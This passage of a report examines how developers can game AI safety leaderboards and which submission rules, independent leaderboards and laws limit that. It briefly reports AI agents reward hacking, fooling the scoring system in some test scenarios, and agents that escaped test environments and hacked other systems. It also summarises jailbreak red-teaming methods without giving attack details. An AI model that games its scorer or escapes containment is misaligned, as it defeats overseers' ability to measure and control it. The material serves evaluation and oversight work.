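Adaptive tuning defeats the corrections differently, by making the score look too good to be luck. Yang and Chen require the developer to fix its set of variants before seeing any results, and they exclude variants built in response to test scores. The coin-flipping attack shows why this condition is needed. After 100 random submissions on a 1,000-item test, the attacker's final entry has no skill but scores about 4.4 standard errors above chance. That score would remain convincing after a Bonferroni correction for about 10,000 hidden tries, yet the attacker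 needed only 101. Exposing the attack requires testing the entry on new items, because no calculation on the published score can reveal it.

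## Rules for submission and publication

An organiser can prevent much of this selection by setting rules before testing starts. Each rule removes one of the developer's choices, and each has a drawback. The evidence on how well such rules work comes from clinical trials, face recognition, computer speed tests and Chatbot Arena, not from safety leaderboards.

### Registering an entry before its score is known

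Under a registration rule, a developer tells the organiser, before anyone knows the score, exactly which model and configuration it will enter. The developer can't then swap in a variant that happened to score higher. The registration also shows that the entry exists, so readers can notice if its result never appears.

A developer could get around the rule by registering 20 variants and advertising one, or by registering something as vague as "our latest model". The organiser therefore has to limit the number of registrations and record the version, system prompt, settings and filters of each entry. Testing variants privately before registering one is less of a problem if the official prompts are new.

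The main drawback of registration is that it could reveal an unreleased model to competitors. The organiser could keep the registration confidential until the model's release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, accepts a similar arrangement for a different purpose. For full credit on one of its criteria, a report must state whether the developer had registered in advance how it would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party.

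*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the categories of harm, the violation rates a test should be able to detect, how testers will sample prompts, and the criteria for a decision. A leaderboard's organiser has already fixed most of these, so the main thing left to register is the entry itself.

### What registration did for clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar temptation, because they can measure many outcomes in a trial and then emphasise the best one in their report. Registries such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov ask researchers to name the main outcome in advance.

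*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%).

Registration may not explain the whole drop. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add much. The institute had also become more involved, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence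 against one other explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with more effective alternatives, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

Their best evidence for registration comes from within the later group. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Two trials succeeded on the main outcome and may overlap with those twelve, so between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) had a positive result to report. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the success rate could have been similar to the rate before 2000.

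A better comparison is between registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison within 32 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. The benefit, measured by odds ratios, looked about 19% larger in trials not registered before they began. The uncertainty interval ran from 35% larger to 2% smaller, so the result is consistent with a useful effect of registration but doesn't establish one.

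Requiring people to report results may matter more than registration alone. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of neuropsychiatric drugs from before and after a US law required such reporting. The share with results on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 10 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished, compared with none of six afterwards. But six is a small sample, and at the old rate there would still have been about an 8% chance that all six were published.

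### How often researchers ignore the rules

The legal duty to report trial results has not produced full compliance. The US medicines regulator, the FDA (2026), found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA's enforcement page showed none in the previous five years. Lawyers told Al-Faruque that some researchers may not know about the requirement or may forget the deadline.

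The FDA has since gone further and sent noncompliance letters to a few companies. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the latest went to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

Even researchers who register a trial may not stick to what they registered. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that a third of 389 trials with a clear advance registration had changed at least one main outcome by the time of publication. Researchers had registered 16.5% of the wider sample of 559 trials only after finishing them. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found that 74% of late-stage trials published in high-impact journals had at least one mismatch between the results in the registry and those in the article.

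Some changes have good reasons. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) stress in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* that a mismatch does not by itself prove bias. But they cite a study in which 19 of the 23 changes that the researchers could assess favoured a statistically significant result.

A leaderboard organiser should find enforcement easier than the FDA does. The organiser holds both the registration and the score, so it can compare them and publish the result without waiting for the developer. It also sets the scoring, which leaves developers less room to change the outcome.

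### Publishing every result

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. This is the most far-reaching of the five reforms they propose:

- publish all results and let nobody retract one
- limit how many private variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time
- retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models
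- choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking instead of favouring large developers
- list every model that the organisers remove

The fourth proposal is meant to address large differences in how often models appear in battles. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while Reka's appeared in at most 3.3%. A fixed safety test doesn't have this problem because every entry answers the same number of prompts.

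A publish-all rule stops developers from hiding poor scores, but the organiser also has to decide which score counts. If a developer's ten variants all appear and readers look only at the best, the headline score is as inflated as before. The organiser could fix this by ranking developers on the average of their variants, or on one variant registered in advance as the main entry. A developer could still avoid the rule by testing on a private copy of the benchmark, or on a similar benchmark, where no organiser sees the scores.

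### How a publish-all rule can worsen coverage

A stronger objection is that developers may not enter at all if they have to publish every score. Disclosure theory predicts that the weakest developers will have the most reason to stay away.

Suppose six developers have models with true violation rates of 1% to 6%. Each takes part in a 1,000-prompt test only if it expects its published rate to be below 5%. At first, each developer privately tests ten equally good variants with independent errors and publishes the best result. Then the organiser starts publishing all ten results and ranks each developer by the average of its ten.

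| True violation rate | Expected rate on display, best of ten | Expected rate on display, publish-all rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 3% | 2.2% | 3% |
| 4% | 3.1% | 4% |
| 5% | 4.0% | Does not enter |
| 6% | 4.9% | Does not enter |
| Average: 3.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The new rule removes the inflation from every score, but the published average moves further from the truth because the two least safe models are no longer listed. The change helps someone choosing among the four remaining models, but it hurts anyone who wants to know how safe the industry is or who already uses one of the missing models.

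The size of this effect depends on how many developers would leave, and the number in the example is an assumption. A developer whose customers insist on a grade can't easily leave, so a board that few buyers consult would probably lose more entries.

### Keeping private feedback useful

Compulsory publication could also discourage developers from looking for faults before release, because every early test would become a permanent public score. Singh and colleagues accept that developers can have valid reasons for private testing, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release.

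The organiser can separate the feedback it gives developers from the scores it publishes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, recommends giving different audiences different levels of detail. Developers may need to know about specific vulnerabilities, while the public needs enough to interpret the results without learning how to attack the model. A board could therefore keep practice runs private and publish every official score, but withhold the prompts that caused failures.

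This would preserve most of the benefit of private testing. It would also let developers estimate their official scores before deciding whether to enter, so they could still withhold weak models.

### Disclosing the number of tries

An organiser could publish the number of variants the developer tested instead of every score. Singh and colleagues also recommend this, and want the count to include past submissions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that journal reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

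If developers disclose how many variants they tried, readers can allow for the selection of a lucky result, though developers can still select one. Readers using Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve would no longer have to guess how many variants are hidden, but they would still need to know how similar the variants were.

The count is useful only if a try is well defined. A developer might say that changing the temperature doesn't create a new variant, although MLCommons would treat it as a new system. An even harder problem is that only the developer can count tests run on its own computers. MLCommons could count runs on its online practice service but not runs of the offline version.

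Reporting only the number of variants tested can also be unfair. A developer that tested 30 variants to find and fix safety problems would look more suspicious than one that tested a single variant and ignored its faults. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go record what they changed at each step, why, and how it affected the results. The guide mostly concerns capability tests, but the same kind of log would help readers of a safety leaderboard distinguish safety fixes from repeated attempts at a better score.

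### Capping or spacing submissions

A cap on submissions limits how many times a developer can try, and a waiting period limits how often. Both reduce the gain from luck and the feedback available for tuning. An organiser that adopts either has less need for a mechanism like the Ladder, which restricts how much information developers get from each score.

A small cap on variants doesn't eliminate the gain from luck, because the first few variants add the most. If the variants are equally good and independent, the best of three still gets 42% of the gain that the best of 27 would. With 3,000 votes per variant on Chatbot Arena, reducing the number from 27 to three would lower the gain from about 13 points to 5.

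The wording of a cap also matters. Singh and colleagues give the example of three variants at a time, which would let a developer test three this week and three more the next. Elsewhere they recommend a limit per model launch, which is stricter. They want that limit to apply to the whole company, because outsiders can't check the type or size of a model that runs on its developer's servers.

NIST has used a waiting period for years in its face recognition tests, which are capability tests. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) write in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that developers may submit only one algorithm every four months, both to "limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data" and to save computing resources. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025, still lists the four-month limit for NIST's main tracks.

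At that pace, a developer would need eight years and eight months to submit as many variants as Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in one month. Each submission would also leave a public record, because NIST promises to publish results quickly, updates its reports whenever a new algorithm finishes the test, and archives them all.

NIST makes it difficult to evade the limit by submitting under several names. Developers must sign a participation agreement, write from an organisation's email address and have a proper web presence. A large company could still try to submit through a subsidiary that meets these requirements.

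Four months may be too long for chatbots, which developers can change much more often. If a test reveals a serious fault and the developer fixes it the next day, customers would see an outdated score for months. A safety leaderboard could allow one early retest after a documented repair and display both scores. But developers would have a reason to describe ordinary tuning as a repair, so the organiser would have to check their claims.

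### What NIST's AI programme says about limits

NIST has published fewer limits for its newer AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). When NIST released the programme's overview on 24 July 2026, AITE had three tests, which measure capability, and results from one model.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page says NIST will make results public. According to the overview, the leaderboard will name each eligible model and show its scores with measures of uncertainty, but the overview doesn't explain what makes a model eligible.

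Neither document sets a cap or a waiting period, and neither says whether a developer can withdraw after seeing its score. Both refer participants to a separate agreement and evaluation plan for detailed requirements, so the face recognition rules may not apply to AITE. Because capacity is limited, NIST plans to accept very few models in the first phase and will test them in the order they arrive.

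Another NIST programme, GenAI, requires anyone who registers for a challenge to make at least one valid submission. Safety leaderboards could borrow this rule. It stops developers from registering and then quietly dropping out, although they could still submit something other than their best model. NIST also bars participants from using their rankings in advertising.

### Rescoring the winner on fresh prompts

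An organiser can let developers choose their best variant, then test it again on new prompts and publish only the second score. This removes the reward for choosing a variant that scored well by luck.

The new score has to replace the old one. If the developer can keep whichever is better, it simply has two tries.

Rescoring only the leader is also unfair. Suppose two developers each choose the best of ten equally good variants, all with a true failure rate of 2%, on a 1,000-prompt test. The leader's new score averages 2%, while the runner-up keeps a lucky score of about 1.5%. The leader would lose first place about four times in five, even though both models are equally safe. Rescoring every entry in the top tier avoids this.

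Fresh prompts cost money to write and check, and they become less secret each time the organiser sends them to a developer's servers. Using fresh prompts also doesn't expose a model that has learned to tailor its answers to the grader.

### Binding a score to a released version

A rule that ties each score to a specific version of a product prevents a developer from submitting one version and selling another. Under this rule, the organiser publishes the score only once the tested version is on sale, and marks the score as out of date when the developer changes that version.

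NIST's face recognition tests meet part of this standard. Developers give NIST the software itself, so they can't quietly change it during the test. Before testing, NIST checks that the software produces the same output on its computers as on the developer's. But NIST defines a submission as software that meets its technical requirements and doesn't require it to be on sale, so an entry could be a prototype. A buyer would have to check that the product contains the algorithm NIST tested.

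Most commercial chatbots run on their developers' servers, so an organiser usually can't keep a copy. It could instead buy ordinary access after the release and test a sample of prompts. Suppose the official test showed a violation rate of 1% on 12,000 prompts. A check with 2,000 prompts would detect the difference nearly nine times in ten if the product's true rate was 2%, but only about one time in eight if it was 1.2%.

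The organiser should use accounts that the developer can't recognise. Otherwise, the developer could send the organiser's requests to the tested version. Repeated checks would cost money, and developers that update often would keep losing their grades. A board could tolerate small updates for a fixed period, say three months, if the product passed a spot check.

MLCommons also runs MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI computer systems. MLPerf deals with prototypes by labelling them. Its categories include "Available on-premise", for systems that customers can install themselves, and "RDI", for research, development or internal systems. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone comparing two systems to point out any difference in category.

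A similar rule would have helped in the Llama 4 case, where the word "Experimental" in the entry's name was not clear enough. The rule could have required the label wherever the score appeared, along with a statement that users couldn't download that version.

### What developers may advertise

MLCommons runs both MLPerf and AILuminate but has very different rules for their unofficial results. A company can advertise an MLPerf result that MLCommons has not reviewed if it clearly marks the result as unverified. Only MLCommons members and approved test partners can submit results for review, so this rule lets others publish too.

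For AILuminate, MLCommons doesn't allow unofficial results even with a label.

| | MLPerf | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unofficial results | Allowed with an "unverified" label | Prohibited |
| When users may publish | Submitters from the official publication date; others two weeks later | After MLCommons publishes the official result |
| What a claim must identify | Submitter, system, benchmark and version | System, benchmark, version, language and retrieval date |

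AILuminate's rule keeps lucky practice grades out of advertisements. It also makes it harder to advertise only the hazard on which a system scored best, because a developer may cite the system's overall grade or link to the published results. Fresh prompts and submission caps would not address this selective advertising.

But the ban applies to critics as well as developers. If an outside researcher runs the open-source practice test on a model that is missing from the official table and gets a poor result, the guidelines forbid publishing it. The rule suppresses some of the evidence that could show readers which models are not being submitted.

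MLPerf's approach would let that researcher publish, but it would also let developers advertise lucky practice results. A compromise would allow unofficial results only if they are labelled as such and published with the number of runs and the average score. Developers could still lie about the number of runs, but it is easier to punish them for a false statement than for leaving the number out.

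Anyone can report a violation of MLCommons' MLPerf rules, and the company responsible must take the material down within three business days of MLCommons notifying it. MLCommons can also publicly name a violator, bar it from submitting again or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. These penalties depend on companies wanting to stay in MLPerf, so they would have less effect on a developer already planning to leave.

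### Marking withdrawn and retired entries

When an entry leaves a board, the organiser can archive its last score with the date, the reason and whether the developer or the organiser removed it. The developer cannot then erase a poor result by withdrawing, and readers can compare the same models over time instead of averages for a changing group.

NIST archives its face recognition reports but normally lists only the two most recent algorithms from each developer on the main pages. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that these pages could omit an older algorithm that outperforms the newer ones. Listing only recent algorithms is reasonable for a buyer who wants a current product, as long as the archive is easy to find.

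NIST also reserves the right to disclose that it received software too slow to finish the test. A safety leaderboard could do the same for systems that block the evaluator or fail to answer. An entry marked "test incomplete" is less informative than a score, but it shows that a test was attempted.

A developer might try to escape its record by giving a slightly changed model a new name. Linking each entry to its predecessors would help, though the organiser would often have to rely on the developer to say how the models are related. A permanent archive can also be unfair to a developer that has fixed a fault, so the old score should carry a clear date and a link to the new one.

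### Which rules work well together

The table below compares several combinations for a developer with ten variants, each with a true violation rate of 2%. Each official or private score comes from 1,000 prompts with independent errors.

| Rules | Average rate on display | What the developer can still do | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit on private tries | 1.35% | Hide the other nine results | Readers can't judge how much luck helped |
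| Cap of three private tries | 1.63% | Hide two results | Less feedback for developers |
| Cap of three, with the number of tries disclosed | 1.63%, but readers can allow for luck | Hide two results | Careful testing may look suspicious |
| Publish every try and rank by the average | 2% | Stay off the board | Weak models may leave |
| Private practice, then one registered official run that the organiser always publishes | 2% | Practise, then stay off the board | Two separate sets of prompts |
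| The same, with product checks and a permanent archive | 2%, with a warning if the product changes | Practise, then stay off the board | Regular retesting |

The last combination looks like the best fit for a safety board. It gives developers private feedback, removes the benefit of a lucky practice run and makes it harder to sell a different version from the one tested. Spacing out official runs, as NIST does, would also limit what developers can learn from repeated official scores. AILuminate already has separate practice and official prompts, which this approach would require.

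It would not stop a developer from using practice runs to learn what the grader accepts, or from deciding not to register after poor practice results. MLCommons could publish the names of all developers that use its online practice service, so that readers would know who had tested a model and then not registered. Some developers would probably respond by switching to the offline version, even though it predicts the official result less reliably.

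## Leaderboards and laws that remove the developer's choice

Even the best submission rules let a developer stay off a leaderboard. An organiser can remove that choice by testing models already on sale, and a government can remove it by law. Selection remains, because somebody still has to choose the models, tests and dates. But the people choosing usually have less to gain from a flattering score than the developers do.

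### Three safety boards from 2026

FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. It measures how hard it is to get past the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the latest flagship model from each of four companies through the developer's own API. They ran 1,500 jailbreaks on each model, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 put together by an experienced tester. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one kind of threat.

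| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. A result of zero doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random tries works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still work.

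The other two boards came out on 1 December. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the security company Gray Swan, covers 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's test of reward hacking, where an AI agent fools the scoring system instead of doing its job properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models with openly available weights did worst as agents, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026).

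The Artificial Analysis Safety Index covers 56 models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models on their developers' endpoints and runs open-weight models itself, without the safety classifiers that a commercial host might add.

These boards can include companies that are missing elsewhere. xAI and NVIDIA, two of the three companies listed without grades on AILuminate's French results page, have each since come last on an organiser-run test. Grok 4.5, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), was the weakest of the four models FAR.AI tested. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November red-teaming competition. 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% against the hardest model.

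Disclosure theory would predict this pattern, but two companies are weak evidence. The tests also differ from AILuminate, and Google did badly on FAR.AI's test even though it took part in AILuminate from the start.

### What the organiser selects

FAR.AI's first release includes no open-weight models and none from China, so it can't help a buyer who is considering DeepSeek. Cost is one likely reason. Timm and colleagues try each of the 1,500 jailbreaks on 40 requests, so every extra model takes 60,000 prompts in the first round of screening alone. They promise to update the board as developers release new models.

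The testing date also affects which models a leaderboard ranks. FAR.AI tested four models in the week of 29 June, then three newer releases from the same companies in the week of 13 July. If it had stopped after the first round, the board would have ranked Grok 4.3 instead of Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 resisted every biological jailbreak, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for it than for Grok 4.3. FAR.AI published results for both versions, so readers can check whether the date favoured anyone. Google had no newer flagship to test that month, but it released Gemini 4 Neon in November, and the July score is poor evidence about that model.

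Gray Swan says it publishes every result, but it doesn't run every test on every model. Its chemical and biological tests cover 54 models each, while the reward hacking test covers 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. Ranking models by their average result could therefore be misleading. Suppose two equally safe models both fail 5% of the time on easy tests and 15% on hard ones. If one takes six easy tests and two hard ones while the other takes eight of each, their averages are 7.5% and 10%. Comparing them only on tests that both took avoids this problem.

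Outsiders also can't easily confirm that every result has been published. Gray Swan's public competitions have tested 147 models since September 2024, nearly twice the number that have reports. The page for the November competition counts 26 tested models but ranks only 24. These gaps may have ordinary explanations, such as old models or different ways of counting. A list of every model tested, with the reason for each omission, would show whether they do.

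The choice of test can matter more than the choice of models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that testers got past the safeguards of all four and obtained feasible attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had perfect results on FAR.AI's board a few months later.

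Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also measured different things. GAO needed one workable plan from each product. FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks that would work on most requests of a given kind, and it excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers. A reader who saw only one of these tests could misjudge how safe Claude and ChatGPT are.

FAR.AI's 75% threshold is also stricter than it looks. Its automatic grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human labellers identified, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have a measured success rate of about 69%, so FAR.AI would not count it as universal. The grader may do better on strong jailbreaks, whose results are less ambiguous. The board probably still undercounts universal jailbreaks, but not by enough to explain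 the gap between the top two models and the bottom two.

Test conditions can favour one group of models. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without classifiers, which is reasonable if the worry is an attacker who downloads the model. But a company that buys the same model from a host with good filters may get a safer product than the one tested. The gap between open and closed models on this index therefore reflects differences in both the models and the protection around them.

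### Commercial ties and what the boards disclose

An organiser that earns money from developers has a reason not to upset them. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* advertises adversarial testing and security services to frontier labs, the kind of company its tracker ranks. The tracker's changelog also credits Meta on the reward hacking benchmark and lists a result for Nemotron with Gray Swan's own product, Cygnet. This listing weakens the usual reason to trust an organiser, which is that it has no product of its own in the table.

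Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft. The supporting partners include AI21, NAVER and other companies that build models. The index began with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that the partners considered most concerning. It leaves out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy because it depends heavily on context. These reasons are sensible. Still, developers that help choose the harms could steer an index towards those they already handle well, though there is no evidence that any of them did.

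Gray Swan is also one of the supporting partners, and its tracker groups general risks into nearly the same five areas. If the two boards give a model similar results, that is weaker evidence than similar results from two organisers who worked separately.

| | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Four flagships and three earlier versions | 78 | 56 |
| Tests | Same set of jailbreaks for every flagship | 17 benchmarks, with uneven coverage | Five evaluations in one index |
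| Results on show | Totals for each flagship; details of attacks withheld | Every result, by its own account; test items withheld | 26 of the 56 models in the launch chart |
| Role for developers | Saw the full report before release and could correct facts | Anyone can report an error; Meta credited on one benchmark | NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks |

FAR.AI gave companies its report after it had run the tests, so they could point out mistakes and start fixing faults but couldn't prepare a special model for the test. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it also tests models for developers, so it may still have ties to the companies it ranks.

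Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is a useful model for disclosing funding. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. Readers can use these figures to judge the risk of bias, though the figures don't prove that its work is unbiased. A safety leaderboard could publish equivalent percentages for its own funding beside its ranking.

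### What testing the public product prevents

When an organiser buys the same access as any customer, the developer can't enter a special checkpoint. Meta's experimental Llama 4, for example, could not have appeared on such a leaderboard. Private testing also becomes less useful. A developer can still run 27 variants through its own copy of a test and release the best one, but the organiser's fresh test then measures the variant that customers get.

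This protection depends on the developer not recognising the organiser. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, many of them about weapons, and a developer could notice that much unusual traffic. It could then apply stricter filters to those accounts, although there is no sign that any of the four companies did. GAO's covert approach makes such special treatment harder.

Developers may suspend ordinary accounts used for testing. GAO counted suspension among the safeguards that its testers triggered. If a leaderboard's organiser leaves out every test that a suspension cut short, the developers that police their users most strictly will be missing from the table. Recording a suspension as a successful defence would be fairer, provided that the organiser also checks how often harmless users lose their accounts.

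A developer can also forbid testing in its terms of service. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that outsiders who find a jailbreak often have no way to report it to the developer. Legal protection for good-faith testing would help small organisers most, since they can least afford a dispute with a large company.

### What public testing cannot see

A developer's most capable model may be unreleased. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that labs often run models internally without safeguards. A leaderboard that tests only public products would give a developer the same score whether or not its internal models were well protected.

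Silent updates are a smaller problem, but they affect every hosted model. A public test measures the product as it was during the week of the test. If an organiser retests every 90 days and the developer changes the model on a random day in between, the old score stays up for 45 days on average after the change.

Outside testers can see much more if the developer cooperates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside evaluators of GPT-5 early checkpoints as well as candidates for the final release, and at least one evaluator had continuous access for two to three weeks. Some could test the model with its filters switched off, or a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Such tests can show whether a product is safe because of the model or only because of a filter.

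Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR will get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

But the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to come back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the hope of future access can influence a current evaluation. The paper criticises AEF-1, an industry standard for independent evaluators that Transluce's policy follows, and also objects that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could meet every financial condition and still go easy on a developer to avoid losing future access. The organiser of a public board has less to fear because it can buy access like anyone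 else.

### What the European Union can demand

A regulator with the legal power to test a model would not need the developer's invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate such a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the developer's documents don't provide enough information. The Commission can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate EU-wide risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

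The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to a model through its interface or by other technical means, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission can also restrict the model's sale.

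These are powers to investigate, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to test every model. If it mostly tests models after a warning, its results will make the industry look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the bias voluntary boards tend to have. Suppose four of 20 models have a serious fault, and warnings lead the Commission to test five models, including three of the faulty ones. Then 60% of the tested models have a serious fault, compared with 20% of all models.

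It is also unclear how much of a company's internal work the Act covers. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission has little power over the unreleased models that public leaderboards can't cover either.

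### Three proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
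| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | An advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for unintended harm that their models do to others |

The MONITOR Act would do most to stop developers from choosing when to be tested, because an advanced model could not go on sale without approval. But the developer would still decide which checkpoint to send for approval, so the regulator would need to confirm the released model matched the approved one. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could follow a model through development, and might see the checkpoints the developer rejected. Most of that draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

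None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Being tested without being ranked

Mandatory testing doesn't give the public a leaderboard. Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish scores, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. A US regulator could likewise approve or block a model without telling buyers how it compared with others.

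Governments already test models without giving the public a ranking. GAO named the four products it tested but labelled the results Platform A to Platform D, so readers can't match a result to a company. It also reported different kinds of attack for different platforms, so the results would not make a fair ranking even with names. Kaiyom and colleagues noted in 2024 that the UK AI Security Institute had reported on five models without identifying them. The institute published its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, after two years of testing. The White House has a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

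An evaluator can usually publish scores while keeping the details of an attack secret. FAR.AI published totals by company and kept the full report for governments, developers and established researchers who request it. Researchers are also trying to make the evidence public without waiting for a law to require it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public dashboard for the risks covered by the EU's code of practice.

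A law requiring comparable scores would have to specify a common test, the version of each model and a publication date. It would also have to provide for the test becoming outdated, which is harder to do in legislation than on a website. Letting the regulator update the test would help, but developers would then have a strong reason to lobby over its contents.

### What compulsion could cost

Mandatory testing would cover developers that currently don't submit their models, and evaluators would no longer need to please a company to get access to its models. It would also create a lot of work for a small number of evaluators. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*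 (Huo, 2026) found open questions about the science and independence of such testing. If the law requires audits before there are enough good evaluators, developers could comply by hiring lenient ones.

Compulsion might also make developers less open. A company that now volunteers early checkpoints and unfiltered versions could decide to provide only what the law requires and let its lawyers handle every request. The risk is greatest if the law covers only finished products, because evaluators would then lose developers' goodwill without gaining access to anything new. If the law guaranteed access to internal models, losing that goodwill would matter less, because evaluators would no longer depend on it for the most useful information.

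For someone choosing between chatbots today, the three organiser-run boards are more useful than any of these laws, because they name products and publish scores. The boards can do little about internal models, which evaluators can test only if the developer invites them or a law gives them access. Only a law would let an evaluator return after a bad report.
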